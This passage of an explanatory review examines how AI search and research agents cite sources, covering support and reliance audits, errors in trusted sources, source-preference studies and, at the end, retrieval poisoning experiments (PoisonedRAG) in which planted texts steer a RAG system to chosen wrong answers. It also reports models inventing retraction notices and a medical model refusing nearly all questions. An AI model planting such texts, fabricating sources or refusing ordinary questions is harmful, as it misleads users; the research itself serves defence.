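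A support score also leaves out the pages an agent should have cited but didn't. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) measures both support and coverage of the needed sources for a small agent that runs on personal hardware. Sources supported 58% of the agent's cited claims, but it cited only about 40% of the sources it needed. The product of the two figures is roughly 0.23. Support rose from 45% to 58% when the model saw more of each page. Giving it the correct sources instead of having it search didn't raise support any further, so the problem was partly that the agent wrote about pages it had read little of.

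Scientists also cite papers that don't support their claims. In a 2025 meta-analysis of 46 studies of medical journals, Christopher Baethge and Hannah Jergas estimated that about 17% of quotations, meaning any statements an author attributes to a reference, were inaccurate, around half of them seriously. The best model in the audit by Onweller and colleagues failed 23% of the time, and most did far worse. The comparison is loose because human reviewers judged the medical papers and the standards differed. Still, it suggests that a sensible target for agents is well short of 100% accuracy and most of the agents in that audit would miss it.

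### The Oumi audit of Google's AI Overviews

The audit that found the wrong date for Bob Marley's museum is unusual because it checked the same answers for both truth and support from their sources. The New York Times asked Oumi to run it. According to The Star, Oumi ran 4,326 Google searches in October 2025, when Gemini 2 handled the most complex questions, and again in February 2026, after the upgrade to Gemini 3. The questions came from SimpleQA, a public OpenAI benchmark with an answer key. Oumi compared each AI Overview with the key and checked whether the linked pages fully supported the answer.

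As mentioned earlier, accuracy rose from 85% to 91%, while the share of correct answers without full support rose from 37% to 56%. In approximate numbers of searches, worked out from those rounded percentages:

| | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, and the links fully support the answer | 2,317 | 1,732 |
| Correct, but the links do not fully support it | 1,360 | 2,205 |
| Wrong | 649 | 389 |

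Google's system made about 260 fewer errors, but it also gave about 585 fewer answers that a reader could confirm from the links. Neither Oumi nor Google has explained the drop in support. Gemini 3 may answer more often from its training and link to related pages that don't fully support the answer. It may also write longer answers, which are harder to support in full because one unsupported detail can make an answer fail the test.

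Google's objection that the answer key contains errors is fair, but those errors have a limited effect. If the key is wrong on 3% of the questions, the measured accuracy can be off by at most 3 percentage points. Oumi also used the same benchmark in both rounds, so mistakes in the key probably don't explain most of the rise. They affect the findings on support even less, because Oumi judged support against the linked pages and used the key only to determine which answers were correct.

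Errors by the automatic judge are a more serious worry for the support figures. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* identifies the judge as HallOumi, Oumi's own model. If HallOumi flags 90% of the answers that lack full support and wrongly flags 10% of the others, solving the equation above for *e* turns 37% and 56% into 34% and 58%. A judge with the same error rates in both rounds would therefore have made the change look smaller than it was. HallOumi could have created the change only if it made more mistakes on Gemini 3's answers, for instance because their wording was harder to match with the pages.

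Google also objected that the questions aren't what people search for, which affects how far the results apply. OpenAI designed SimpleQA for models without web access and chose questions that at least one model had got wrong, so everyday searches are probably easier. The Decoder points out that the audit also has no comparison with ordinary search results, so it doesn't show whether people would have done better by reading the pages themselves.

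Sometimes the system found the right page but misread it. When asked which river runs to the west of Goldsboro, North Carolina, it found a suitable tourism website but answered the Neuse River instead of the Little River. The type of source only weakly indicated whether an answer was wrong. Facebook, the second most cited site, appeared in 7% of the wrong answers and 5% of the correct ones. Reddit was the fourth most cited site.

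### Testing whether the model used the source

Support audits compare a finished sentence with a page, so they can't show whether the model relied on the page or added it afterwards. A system's citations can even support its claims better when it stops relying on sources to write them. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compared methods that cite while writing with methods that finish the text and then look for sources, mostly using the same small model. Two library experts found that the evidence backed every claim in 78% of the answers with citations added afterwards, compared with 69% of those with citations added during writing. A developer who looks only at support would choose to add citations afterwards.

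Testing reliance means changing what the model reads, as Wallat and colleagues did in the phrase-insertion test described earlier. They used questions that real users had asked, each with five Wikipedia passages, and after inserting the phrase they counted only the cases in which it reappeared in the new answer. In one case, they added "Carl Weathers", the name of the actor who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, to a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, and Command R+ cited that passage for the actor. The published version of the study, *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (2025), gives these counts:

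| Where the phrase went | Tests | Phrase reappeared | Model cited the altered passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passage retrieved for an unrelated question | 1,344 | 936 | 116 (12%) |
| A passage the model had judged relevant but not cited | 702 | 476 | 273 (57%) |
| A passage the model had cited for something else | 829 | 525 | 290 (55%) |

The 57% is therefore a share of 476 passages that the researchers had altered to attract a citation. It doesn't mean that 57% of ordinary citations lack reliance on the cited source, although the abstract can be read that way because it states that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) applies the figure to citations in "current attributed RAG systems" generally, but the experiment used only one model. An auditor would probably mark that paper's citation for the figure as partially supported.

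The figure also excludes tests in which the phrase didn't reappear. Counting all 702 tests would lower it to 39%. Khan and Bhuyan argue against excluding those tests because the chosen words came back in 60% to 74% of answers even when nothing was inserted, so the words' reappearance doesn't show that the insertion had any effect. Khan and Bhuyan's rates, mentioned earlier, are much lower because they counted every test and used a different model.

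The researchers also ran the test without the phrase, a comparison that the original test lacked. This matters most for passages that the model already cites for another sentence. With the phrase inserted, the new answer cited such a passage somewhere between 79% and 90% of the time. Without the phrase the figure was 100%, because the researchers had picked those passages for being cited, so the high rate is not evidence that the phrase caused the citations. For passages from unrelated questions, without the phrase the model cited the passage in only 17 of 7,625 cases, so nearly all of the effect there came from the inserted words.

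Wallat and colleagues checked whether an altered passage contained enough information to produce the answer. Given only that passage, the model reproduced the original phrase in 14% to 21% of cases, compared with 30% to 43% when given passages it had originally cited. Most of the altered passages were therefore poor evidence, but a few words can still act as a hint, so the model may have used some of the altered passages it cited.

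van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the cause inside Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. They ran each question twice, once with a sentence that answers it, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and once with an irrelevant sentence. Then they copied parts of the model's internal activity from one run into the other to find out which parts made it add a citation. A match between a name in the question and the same name in the document, here Uganda, had a strong influence. The model's internal representation of the answer, Kampala, mattered less than they had expected.

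Citing and answering were also partly separable. By strengthening the components involved in citation by 20%, van Dort and Heuss restored more than 90% of missing citations with almost no effect on the answers. They studied one small model and very short documents, so larger models may work differently. But if models cite by matching names, that would help explain why so many citations lead to a page that is on the right topic but doesn't contain the claimed fact.

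### When several sources give the same answer

The most direct test of reliance is to remove a document and ask again. *The Deterministic Horizon* defines a score for this, where *d* is the document and *c* is the claim:

*score = P(c | d present) − P(c | d removed)*

If a model gives 1986 as the museum's opening year 90% of the time with a page and 30% of the time without it, the page scores 0.6, the difference between the two rates. A page stating that Berlin is the capital of Germany scores close to zero, because the model learned that in training and gives the same answer without the page.

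The score is hard to interpret when two pages contain the same fact. Removing either one leaves the other, so both can score zero even if the model took its answer from one of them. Removing both at once would show whether the model needed at least one of the pages, but not which one it used.

Comparing an answer with its sources can't always show which source the model used. Feng (2026) gives a short proof in *GT-FENG*. If two sources contain the same value, the answer looks the same whichever one the model used. A method that uses only the question, the answer and the sources must then give the same result in both cases, so if it names a single source, it is wrong in one of them.

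Feng's examples are wrong answers about Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes. Its income limits vary by state. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave 41% of the federal poverty level as Oklahoma's limit for parents in July 2025. That was Iowa's limit at the time, but it had also been Oklahoma's in 2018 and, under a different way of reporting the figure, in 2022. An auditor with only the current limits would conclude that the model had confused two states, while one with Oklahoma's old records might conclude that its answer was out of date.

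This happens often enough to change the overall findings. When Feng compared wrong answers from nine models with current records, 58.6% matched only other states' limits. That share fell to 33.1% after he added other records for the state in question. About 60% of the fall could be expected by chance, because the added records gave the answers more numbers to match. The rest reflected a real link between the wrong answers and the state's own records.

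He also ran a test in which he knew the source. He gave seven open models a prompt containing a reference entry with an incorrect limit, taken from another state or from the same state's past. The models repeated the incorrect limit in 90% of their answers. When the limit came from another state, choosing at random among the states with that limit would have identified the source state only 59% of the time.

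Feng's proof applies equally to citations, although Feng's models weren't citing anything. If three pages give 1986 and the answer gives 1986, nobody can tell from the match which page the model used. To investigate, a researcher can give each page a different year and see which one the model repeats. The result only suggests which page the model used before the change, because a model may treat pages that disagree differently from pages that agree.

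### False claims with accurate citations

A claim can be false even if its citation passes tests of both support and reliance, because the cited page may be wrong. Ben Avraham and colleagues, most of them at Amazon Web Services, tested how well audits detect this, using 15 pairs of claims. Each pair had a true claim and a false claim on the same subject, each with a page that supports it. In one pair, the true claim is that illicit activity makes up less than 1% of cryptocurrency transactions. The false claim is that the figure for bitcoin is about 46%, and it cites a 2019 study that reports this.

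In one test, researchers started with 15 true claims and replaced more and more of them with false counterparts, running two checkers at each stage. The checker from DeepResearch Bench, an existing benchmark, compares each claim with its cited page. Its score stayed at about 100% even when every claim was false. The researchers' own checker ignores the citations and searches the web itself. Its score fell almost in proportion to the increase in false claims.

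The steady support score follows from the design, because the researchers chose a matching page for every false claim. The result for the searching checker is more informative, but 15 pairs is a very small sample, and some of the false claims are not clearly false. One states that widespread use of electric cars "may increase emissions", which is hard to refute because of the hedge. Others are plain myths, such as that the Earth is flat or that people use only 10% of their brains.

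The same researchers then scored three open-source research agents with their own measures, including the citation score on which the bridge answer got 70%.

| Agent | Citation score | Factual accuracy score |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain Open Deep Research | 15.9 | 44.6 |
| Smolagents Open Deep Research | 4.8 | 58.2 |
| Tongyi Deep Research | 1.0 | 55.1 |

The agent with the best citations had the lowest accuracy of the three. That doesn't establish a trend, because there were only three agents and they were built on different models. The other two had lower citation scores mainly because they rarely linked a claim to a particular source.

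The searching checker depends on sources too. For each claim it writes neutral queries, such as "current inflation rate" instead of "inflation dropped to 2%", so that the search doesn't favour pages that agree. It collects passages for and against the claim, and a model labels the claim as supported, partly supported, contradicted or unverifiable. The score is

*(supported + ½ · partly supported) / (supported + partly supported + contradicted)*

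The calculation excludes claims that the checker could not verify, so a report with six supported claims, one contradicted claim and three unverifiable claims scores 6/7, or 86%.

This works well for famous myths, because many pages refute them. For a false claim about an obscure subject, the search might find nothing, in which case the claim wouldn't affect the score. It might instead find only the page the agent cited, or copies of it, and the checker would then count the claim as true.

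## Errors in trusted sources and how models respond

A model can cite a trusted source accurately and still make a false claim if the source is wrong. How often this happens depends on how often trusted sources contain errors and on what the model does when it encounters an error.

### Contradictions in Wikipedia

Researchers can look for contradictions within Wikipedia, even though nobody can check all of it against the world. Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, built a system that takes one fact from an article, searches the rest of English Wikipedia for conflicting passages, and shows likely conflicts to a person. The system flagged 44 of 700 randomly chosen facts, and the researchers confirmed that 23 of the 700 (3.3%, with a 99% confidence interval from 1.6% to 5.0%) contradicted something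 elsewhere in Wikipedia.

The real share of contradictions is probably higher, because the system misses some. It also differs from the share of false facts. Some of the 23 facts may be true, since the error may be in the statement that conflicts with them, and the method can't find errors that no other article contradicts. Semnani and colleagues also give rates by subject, from 17.7% for history down to 5.6% for mathematics. These are hard to reconcile with an overall rate of 3.3%, so they are more useful as a ranking than as estimates.

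Most of the errors are small. In a larger set of contradictions from Wikipedia's most important articles, 55% were numerical, and 42% of those were off by one, often in a date. A bigger error concerns the French title of Duke of Châtellerault. One article dates it to 1515, but a table elsewhere dates it 23 years earlier, to the year its recipient was born.

An agent that stops at the first page supporting a claim won't notice if other pages contradict it. Fact-checking benchmarks have the same weakness. In FEVEROUS, other Wikipedia passages contradict 7.3% of the claims that the answer key marks as supported, so the correct verdict on those claims depends on which article the checker opens.

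### Official texts and their corrections

Governments correct their texts too, but the uncorrected versions often stay online. When the European Union finds a mistake in a published law, it issues a corrigendum, a notice of what the law should have said, and leaves the original publication unchanged. The EU's legal website offers a consolidated version that includes the correction, but anyone who copied the original still has the error.

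In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (2026) checked whether official corrections to EU legal texts had reached EurlexResources, a public dataset for training legal language models. Of the 2,082 corrections that the search could test, 1,989 (95.5%) had not. Because this figure covers only known errors, it doesn't show how common errors are in EU law. In a random sample of 100, 46 affected the meaning, a figure, a cross-reference, the responsible authority or the scope of a rule. Without scope, the most debatable category, the count falls to 20. For example, the French text of a 2002 directive required certain records to be kept for at least one year, but the corrected text requires two.

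The errors had also spread to other websites. Gracia found web pages that reproduced 124 of 1,764 corrected errors, and 113 of these were on pages outside the EU's own sites. Web pages also still repeated 60 of 2,321 errors that editors had officially corrected in internet standards, although a stricter rule for dating the corrections left only two.

These counts need some caution. An AI model did almost all the reading and classification, and a law student reviewed only selected examples. The search rule for EurlexResources failed its first accuracy check and passed a second after Gracia changed it. Gracia also co-founded a company that develops knowledge tools for businesses. Still, the basic finding is plausible, because the dataset contains laws as first published and Gracia found no corrigenda in the files he checked.

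An agent that cites the original French directive for a one-year period would pass an audit that checks whether cited sources support an agent's claims. A reader who followed the link would find the same error on an official page, with nothing in the text to suggest that it was out of date.

Sometimes a revision is disputed. In November 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention changed its web page on vaccines and autism, which had rejected a link between them. The new version stated that "vaccines do not cause autism" was not an evidence-based claim. The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical organisations objected that many large studies had found no link. An agent that always deferred to a government health agency would have changed its answer that day, although the research hadn't changed.

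### Retracted papers that stay in use

Journals withdraw unsound papers by publishing a retraction notice. A retraction doesn't always mean that the finding is false, since a plagiarised result may well be true. Among the retracted papers that Gracia matched in peS2o, a large training dataset of scientific papers, 27% of the notices gave errors or unreliable results as a reason. Other reasons included fake papers or manipulated peer review (22%), plagiarism (11%) and duplicate publication (10%). Whatever the reason, the journal no longer stands behind the paper, so a citation to it gives a claim much weaker support than it appears to.

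Gracia estimates that the peS2o dataset contains about 12,200 retracted papers, and that for 79% of them nothing in the dataset mentions the retraction. Scientists also keep citing retracted papers. Of 397 retracted papers, 212 (53%) were cited at least once a year or more after the retraction. Most had few or no such late citations (the median was one), but a few remained influential, and a single paper received 637 of the 2,210 late citations.

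Wikipedia's editors are slow to correct citations of retracted papers. In *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*, Shi, Yu and colleagues (2025) traced 1,181 such citations through the encyclopedia's edit histories. Editors had added 51.5% of them before the retraction and another 20.1% afterwards without a warning. These citations stayed uncorrected for a median of 3.68 years. Editors took longer to correct citations of papers that scientists had cited often, which are also the ones that look most trustworthy to an agent that judges by reputation.

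Shi and colleagues counted a citation as corrected only when an editor had removed it or put a warning in the main text. A Wikipedia bot also flags retracted papers in the reference list, where some readers will see the warning. An agent would see it only if its search tool returns the reference list with the article.

### How an invented name gained a source

An error can also produce the source that later supports it. In July 2008 Dylan Breves, a 17-year-old student from New York, edited Wikipedia's article on the coati, a relative of the raccoon, to say that the animal was also known as "a Brazilian aardvark". He had made the name up after he and his brother mistook some coatis for aardvarks on a trip to Brazil, so he gave no source. By 2014, when Eric Randall told the story in *The New Yorker*, the name had appeared on hundreds of websites, in British newspapers and in a book from a university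 press, and the Wikipedia article cited a 2010 *Telegraph* article as evidence for it. Randall found no online mention of the name from before Breves's edit.

The new citation appeared to satisfy Wikipedia's rules, since a national newspaper had used the name. The claim had been in Wikipedia for two years before the article cited as its source was published, and an agent could detect the circular sourcing only by comparing those dates. By 2014, the name had spread enough that some people arguably did call the animal a Brazilian aardvark. Repetition can make a name correct, but not a wrong date or drug dose.

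AI systems have begun to cite reference pages that other AI systems wrote. In October 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that AI writes and edits. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Concern Grows as ChatGPT References Musk's Grokipedia in Factual Answers* describes tests by *The Guardian* in which OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cited Grokipedia as a source. According to a report by The Verge, reproduced in beSpacific's *ChatGPT isn't the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk's Grokipedia*, the marketing firm Ahrefs found Grokipedia in more than 263,000 ChatGPT responses to 13.6 million prompts, or about 1.9%.

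Storyboard18's *Elon Musk's Grokipedia begins surfacing in AI citations, raising accuracy concerns* reports that another firm, Profound, put Grokipedia at only 0.01% to 0.02% of ChatGPT's daily citations. Profound counted citations rather than responses, but that explains only part of the gap. If each response had ten links, 1.9% of responses would still mean about 0.19% of citations. The firms probably used different prompts as well.

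None of these figures measures how often the cited pages were wrong. A more immediate problem is that an agent citing both Wikipedia and Grokipedia for the same fact would often be counting one source twice, even though the two may look independent. Trinity College Dublin's *Study on Grokipedia's right-leaning news sources* compared nearly 18,000 articles across the two encyclopedias and found that many closely resembled each other, while a substantial group differed markedly in sourcing and political leaning.

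### Whose facts win

When an agent finds documents that contradict each other, it has to choose between them or report the conflict. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) measured how much a source's name affects that choice.

The study used invented facts so that no model could know the answers from training. It described 373 fictional people, places, products and other entities, each in a table. Each test paired a table with a copy that differed in one plausible detail, such as a person's nationality, for a total of 7,440 conflicting pairs. The sources were also fictional, so no real newspaper's reputation could affect the results. They included government agencies, newspapers, social media users and named individuals.

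A model read both tables and chose between answer A and answer B. The researchers recorded the probability it assigned to A, first without sources and then with a source above each table:

*source preference = P(A with sources) − P(A without sources)*

For example, a model might give answer A a probability of 50% without sources and 65% when A comes from a government agency and B from a social media user. Its preference for the agency would be 15 percentage points. Every pair appeared in both orders, because models often favour an answer because of its position.

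The researchers tested 13 open models with between 3 and 72 billion parameters. All of them favoured a table with a source over one marked as having none. In the models' combined ranking, government agencies came first, followed by newspapers, and then individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 preferred both agencies and newspapers to either individuals or social media users. All 13 also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers, while a person's age, gender or academic title had little effect.

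This ranking is a reasonable default. But the models' choices didn't always match their answers about credibility. When the researchers asked directly which of two sources was more credible, the models' answers mostly followed the same ranking more strongly, but in 38 of 195 comparisons they significantly favoured the opposite source. A developer therefore can't learn how a model will treat sources just by asking it.

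Most models also gave a low probability to "Can't be answered" when the researchers added it as an option, even though only the source could help decide between the conflicting tables in these tests.

### Repetition beats credibility

Schuster and colleagues then used three methods to give the claim from social media an advantage in numbers over the claim from a government agency.

| How the social media claim appeared | Average change in source preference |
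|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two different users | 33.9 points |
| One table with both users named above it | 6.2 points |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30.0 points |

Whenever the table appeared twice, all 13 models switched to the social media claim. When a single table came from two users, they still preferred the government agency. Repeating the text therefore had a large effect and adding a second source had a small one. Under the probability model, the effects should be roughly reversed, because only the second user could have added evidence.

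The researchers told the models to assess the credibility of the sources behind each answer and not to let simple repetition influence their choice. This weakened the effect of repetition, but most models still didn't return to their original ranking.

Fine-tuning worked better. Schuster and colleagues took Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, and trained a copy of it on 1,500 conflicting pairs. The training minimised

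*loss = 0.2 · D(original, copy; no repetition) + 0.8 · D(original without repetition, copy with repetition)*

where *D* measures how far apart two sets of answer probabilities are. The first term keeps the copy close to the original model on ordinary conflicts. The second trains it to answer as the original would have answered if nothing had been repeated.

They combined this with an instruction to consider credibility. When an unsourced claim appeared twice against a claim from a government agency, the effect of the repetition fell 79%, from 45.9 points to 9.6. The model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the agency. The training had used only newspapers and individuals as sources, so the improvement carried over to kinds of source the model hadn't seen.

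The method preserves the model's original ranking of sources, right or wrong. If a government page contains the error, the fine-tuned model will be harder to correct, even when several users repeat the right figure. It is also unclear how well the method works outside this setting, because the researchers fine-tuned only one small model and all their documents were short tables. Deleting duplicates would have worked just as well on identical tables, but not on pages that reword a claim. The 13 models are also older and smaller than those behind current agents, and they had to answer without reasoning first.

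Models' ratings of real websites are only a rough guide to credibility. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2026) describes a test by Yang and Menczer in which nine models rated websites by name. The models' ratings correlated at 0.79 with each other but only about 0.50 with those of human experts. A second model will therefore often repeat the first one's mistake. Eldifrawi and colleagues propose judging a site by checking the articles it publishes, with more weight on recent ones. This method also works for sites too new to have a reputation.

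### False claims in hospital notes and on Reddit

In a 2026 study in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Mahmud Omar and colleagues tested whether 20 models would accept false medical advice from different kinds of text. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* describes the three sets of text they used. The first contained real hospital discharge notes, and two physicians added one false recommendation to each. The second contained 140 false health claims that physicians chose from public forum posts. The third contained short invented clinical cases that physicians had checked. The researchers asked each model whether the text contained incorrect or fabricated medical information.

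The models accepted the false claim in 50,108 of 158,000 neutrally worded tests (31.7%), according to HCPLive's *Mapping Medical Misinformation Risks in the Age of Generative AI*. The rate was 46.1% for the discharge notes and 8.9% for the social media posts. One note advised a patient with bleeding in the oesophagus to drink cold milk to soothe the symptoms, and several models accepted this as ordinary advice.

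According to Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, study co-leader Eyal Klang concluded that how a claim is written affects these models more than whether it is correct. The comparison between hospital notes and forum posts is weak evidence for that. Dennstädt, in *Medical False Statements*, describes the false claims in the two sets as the same or similar, but the physicians wrote new claims for the notes and collected existing rumours from forums for the posts. A model may have been trained on many texts debunking those rumours. Claims such as the benefits of rectal garlic are also easier to reject than a plausible line about milk in a genuine hospital document.

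The invented clinical cases also count against Klang's explanation. They were realistic and clinical, yet the models seldom accepted the false claims in them, so clinical style alone can't explain the high acceptance rate for discharge notes. A better test would put the same false sentence in a discharge note and in a forum post of the same length.

The study also includes a fairer test of deference, in which the researchers presented each claim with different arguments in its favour. The models accepted a claim more often when the prompt added that an experienced senior clinician had confirmed it. When the prompt appealed to the claim's popularity, acceptance fell to 11.9%. This contrasts with the effect of repetition in *Whose Facts Win?*. A model may treat an explicit appeal to popularity as a warning sign and still favour a claim that appears twice.

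OpenAI's GPT-4o accepted 10.6% of the false claims, while Gemma-3-4B accepted 63.6%. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters averaged above 45%, and those with more than 30 billion mostly stayed below 25%. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the best current models may well do better. One medical model scored 0% because it refused to answer nearly all the questions, so a low acceptance rate alone doesn't show that a model handles false claims well.

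### Answers from retracted papers

A model can use its medical knowledge to recognise a false recommendation, but it usually has to know about a retraction to recognise a retracted paper. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 retracted papers that had attracted wide attention. Without web access, the models wrongly answered in 82% to 88% of cases that the paper had not been retracted. All three were wrong about 125 of the 161 papers.

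Even the correct answers often came with false reasons. Google's Gemma 3 correctly said that a paper on superconductivity had been retracted, but the concerns it described about fabricated data didn't match the journal's notice. When models wrongly described sound papers as retracted, they sometimes invented a complete retraction notice.

Models may not mention a retraction unless asked about it. In an earlier test by Thelwall and colleagues, ChatGPT wrote 6,510 assessments of 217 papers that had been retracted or had raised serious concerns. None of the assessments mentioned the retractions or concerns, according to Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*. *MIT Technology Review* tested AI tools sold for research with questions based on 21 retracted papers. Ai2 ScholarQA referred to 17 of the papers, Perplexity to 11 and Elicit to five, according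 to an extract on beSpacific.

In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues tested nine free AI tools in mid-2025 on 15 retracted papers. For each paper, they asked every tool to give an overview of the topic, list relevant articles, summarize the paper, say whether it had been retracted, and explain why. ChatGPT 5 did best, with all five answers correct for eight papers. SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, which are designed for research, didn't get all five right for any paper.

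The zeros partly result from strict scoring, since one vague answer about the reason for a retraction was enough to fail a paper. The gap was smaller on overviews and lists of articles, where the research tools included six to eight of the 15 retracted papers without warning and the general chatbots included two to six. The chatbots may have done better partly because they searched less well, since a tool that never found a paper also avoided the error.

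The librarian Aaron Tay found that several academic and general research tools flagged a well-known retracted paper (*How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*). This shows that flagging retractions is feasible. It doesn't require scientific judgement, because software can look up each cited paper in the Retraction Watch database before the agent answers.

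*Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes a score based on such lookups, equal to 1 minus the share of supporting citations that go to retracted papers without a warning. An answer with 20 supporting citations, one of them to a retracted paper without a warning, scores 0.95. An answer with a high score can still contain a serious error, because its main recommendation may be based on the one retracted paper. *Dead Science Walking* acknowledges that a high score isn't reassuring in itself and that the measure is most informative on contested subjects, where retractions are concentrated.

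### Judging an argument by its author

A model can also give the source too much weight. An argument's strength usually depends on its reasoning and evidence, which a reader can inspect directly, so the same text should get much the same rating whoever is named as its author. In *Epistemic Constitutionalism*, Loi (2026) reports tests in which models' ratings of the same text changed with the named author.

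Loi first ran an exploratory audit in which models rated short political arguments attributed to different people. Claude Sonnet 4 gave an argument for keeping Germany's constitutional limit on public debt 0.65 out of 1 when no author was named. It gave the same text 0.60 when the named author was a politician from the centre-left SPD, and explained that the position seemed inconsistent with her party's usual views. This inconsistency may be a reason to doubt the attribution, but it doesn't make the argument weaker. Loi presented the attributions one after another in the same conversation, so earlier ratings may have affected later ones.

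A preregistered study, for which Loi fixed the methods in advance, avoided this by using separate requests. It collected 2,976 ratings and crossed each pair of arguments with a pair of sources. The clearest result came from OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol:

| Argument about US AI policy | Attributed to CODEPINK, an anti-war group | Attributed to College Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| National security | 0.359 | 0.639 |
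| Civil rights | 0.742 | 0.721 |

Changing the named source changed one argument's score by 0.28 and the other's by almost nothing. Greater trust in College Republicans alone would have raised both scores under that name, and a difference in argument strength alone would have produced the same gap under both names. The model probably marked down an argument that didn't fit its supposed author, though Loi doesn't claim to have isolated the cause. The study had no ratings without a named source, so it can't show whether CODEPINK's name lowered the score or College Republicans' name raised it. GPT-4o showed only small effects of this kind.

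Loi objects that the models mixed up three questions: whether the source really made the argument, whether the source is credible, and whether the argument is good. Loi doesn't conclude that models should ignore sources. If a reader can't check a claim, it matters who is making it and what they stand to lose. An environmental group that admits a benefit of nuclear power, for example, may deserve extra credibility because it is speaking against its expected position. An agent could answer the three questions separately and use the source's credibility only for premises it can't check.

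### When overriding a source pays

A model that always follows its documents repeats their errors. A model that relies on its own judgement will correct some of those errors, but it will also reject some documents that were right. Let *e* be the share of documents that are wrong, *r* the share of wrong documents that the model rejects, and *f* the share of correct documents that it rejects. Let *q* be the probability that its own answer is right after it rejects a wrong document. Always following the documents gives an accuracy of 1 − *e*. Overriding them changes accuracy by

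*change = e · r · q − (1 − e) · f*

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model rejects 80% of wrong documents (*r*) and 10% of correct ones (*f*). After rejecting a wrong document, it answers correctly 70% of the time (*q*), and after rejecting a correct one, it answers wrongly. If 5% of documents are wrong, a model that always accepts them is 95% accurate, and rejecting some lowers this to 88%. If 30% are wrong, rejecting some raises accuracy from 70% to 80%. The break-even error rate is *f*/(*f* + *rq*), or about 15%. With these figures, the model should defer to a source with a lower error rate, such as a good encyclopedia, and use its own judgement on one with a higher rate, such as an unreliable forum.

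Early tests found that models deferred too much to documents that were wrong. In 2024 Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and James Zou published ClashEval, which tested six leading models of the time on more than 1,200 questions about subjects such as drug doses and Olympic records, using documents with altered answers. The models adopted the false answer more than 60% of the time, even though they had known the correct one. They were less likely to adopt it if it was far from the truth or they had been confident in their original answer. The researchers improved accuracy by comparing the model's confidence with and without the document and keeping the answer it was more confident in.

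Confidence helps only if the model can tell good documents from bad ones, and Thelwall's results show how much this depends on the question. His three models recognised only 15% of the retracted papers on average, but they wrongly described just 0.11% of the other papers as retracted. If keeping a sound paper matters as much as discarding a retracted one, discarding the papers these models flag helps an agent once more than about 0.7% of its papers are retracted. The true threshold is probably higher, because famous retractions are easier to recognise.

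Thelwall also asked the models whether papers contained clear errors in their methods. GPT-OSS 120B reported such errors in 89% of the papers on which it gave a verdict, and Gemma 3 reported them in almost all. When Thelwall checked 30 of the papers by hand, he found only two plausible cases. Even if GPT-OSS caught every flawed paper, an agent that discarded everything it flagged would discard more sound papers than flawed ones unless nearly half the papers were flawed. The models' confident descriptions of errors made their judgement on this question seem much more useful than it was.

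A model's independent judgement works best when a claim conflicts with things the model has good reason to believe. A model with general medical knowledge can see that cold milk doesn't treat internal bleeding. But it can't tell from general knowledge whether an employer must keep records for one year or two. Either rule would make sense, so the model needs another document to check facts like this.

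Gracia asked five models 59 questions about corrected passages of EU law, without giving them documents. They committed to one version of the law in 127 of 295 answers, and 45% of those gave the uncorrected version. Only one of the 295 answers was some form of "I don't know." On a rule about plastics in contact with food, all five models answered that a test was optional, although the corrected text makes it mandatory.

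Gracia then showed the models both versions and asked which one applied. They chose the corrected version 53% of the time, little better than chance, and the four larger models mostly picked whichever came second. Naming the law made no difference. But when each version had a date and a label identifying it as the original or the corrigendum, the four larger models chose correctly 99% to 100% of the time, and the smallest model 65%.

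The labels made the question easy, because the prompt also explained that one version came from a corrigendum. An agent could have the same information in practice, since EU law, internet standards and scientific journals all publish their corrections in machine-readable form. For these sources, looking up corrections is a better use of an agent's effort than guessing which official statements are wrong. But the agent must get the label from the official record, because anyone can write "corrected version" at the top of a false page.

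## Experiments with planted documents

A person who writes "corrected version" at the top of a false page still has to get the page in front of a model. The search must return the planted text for the question, and the model must then prefer it to the other texts and to what it learned in training:

*P(planted answer) = P(search returns the text) × P(model adopts its answer, given that it was returned)*

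Outsiders can influence both which texts a RAG system retrieves and what its model accepts from them. Search tools rank texts largely by how well they match a question, and anyone can write about any question. The models are also meant to accept facts they didn't already know. Checking the citation doesn't help, because the planted text supports the answer.

### Five texts among millions

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025) planted five texts per question in three databases of 2.7 million to 8.8 million passages from Wikipedia and the web. The simulated attacker knows the question, picks a wrong answer and can add texts to the database, but can't read the database or query the model. In the stricter version, the attacker also has no access to the retriever, the software that selects passages. Even then, a system using Google's PaLM 2 gave the planted answer to 97%, 99% and 91%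 of the questions across the three databases. Without the planted texts, it answered 70% to 83% correctly.

The size of the databases gave almost no protection, because the system read only five passages per question and 89% to 100% of them were planted. The model therefore had little or no genuine text to compare them with. These success rates show that planted texts can displace genuine ones, but they don't show which a model follows when it reads both. In a more informative test, the system read 50 passages, about a tenth of them planted, and still gave the planted answer to 41% of the questions for one database.

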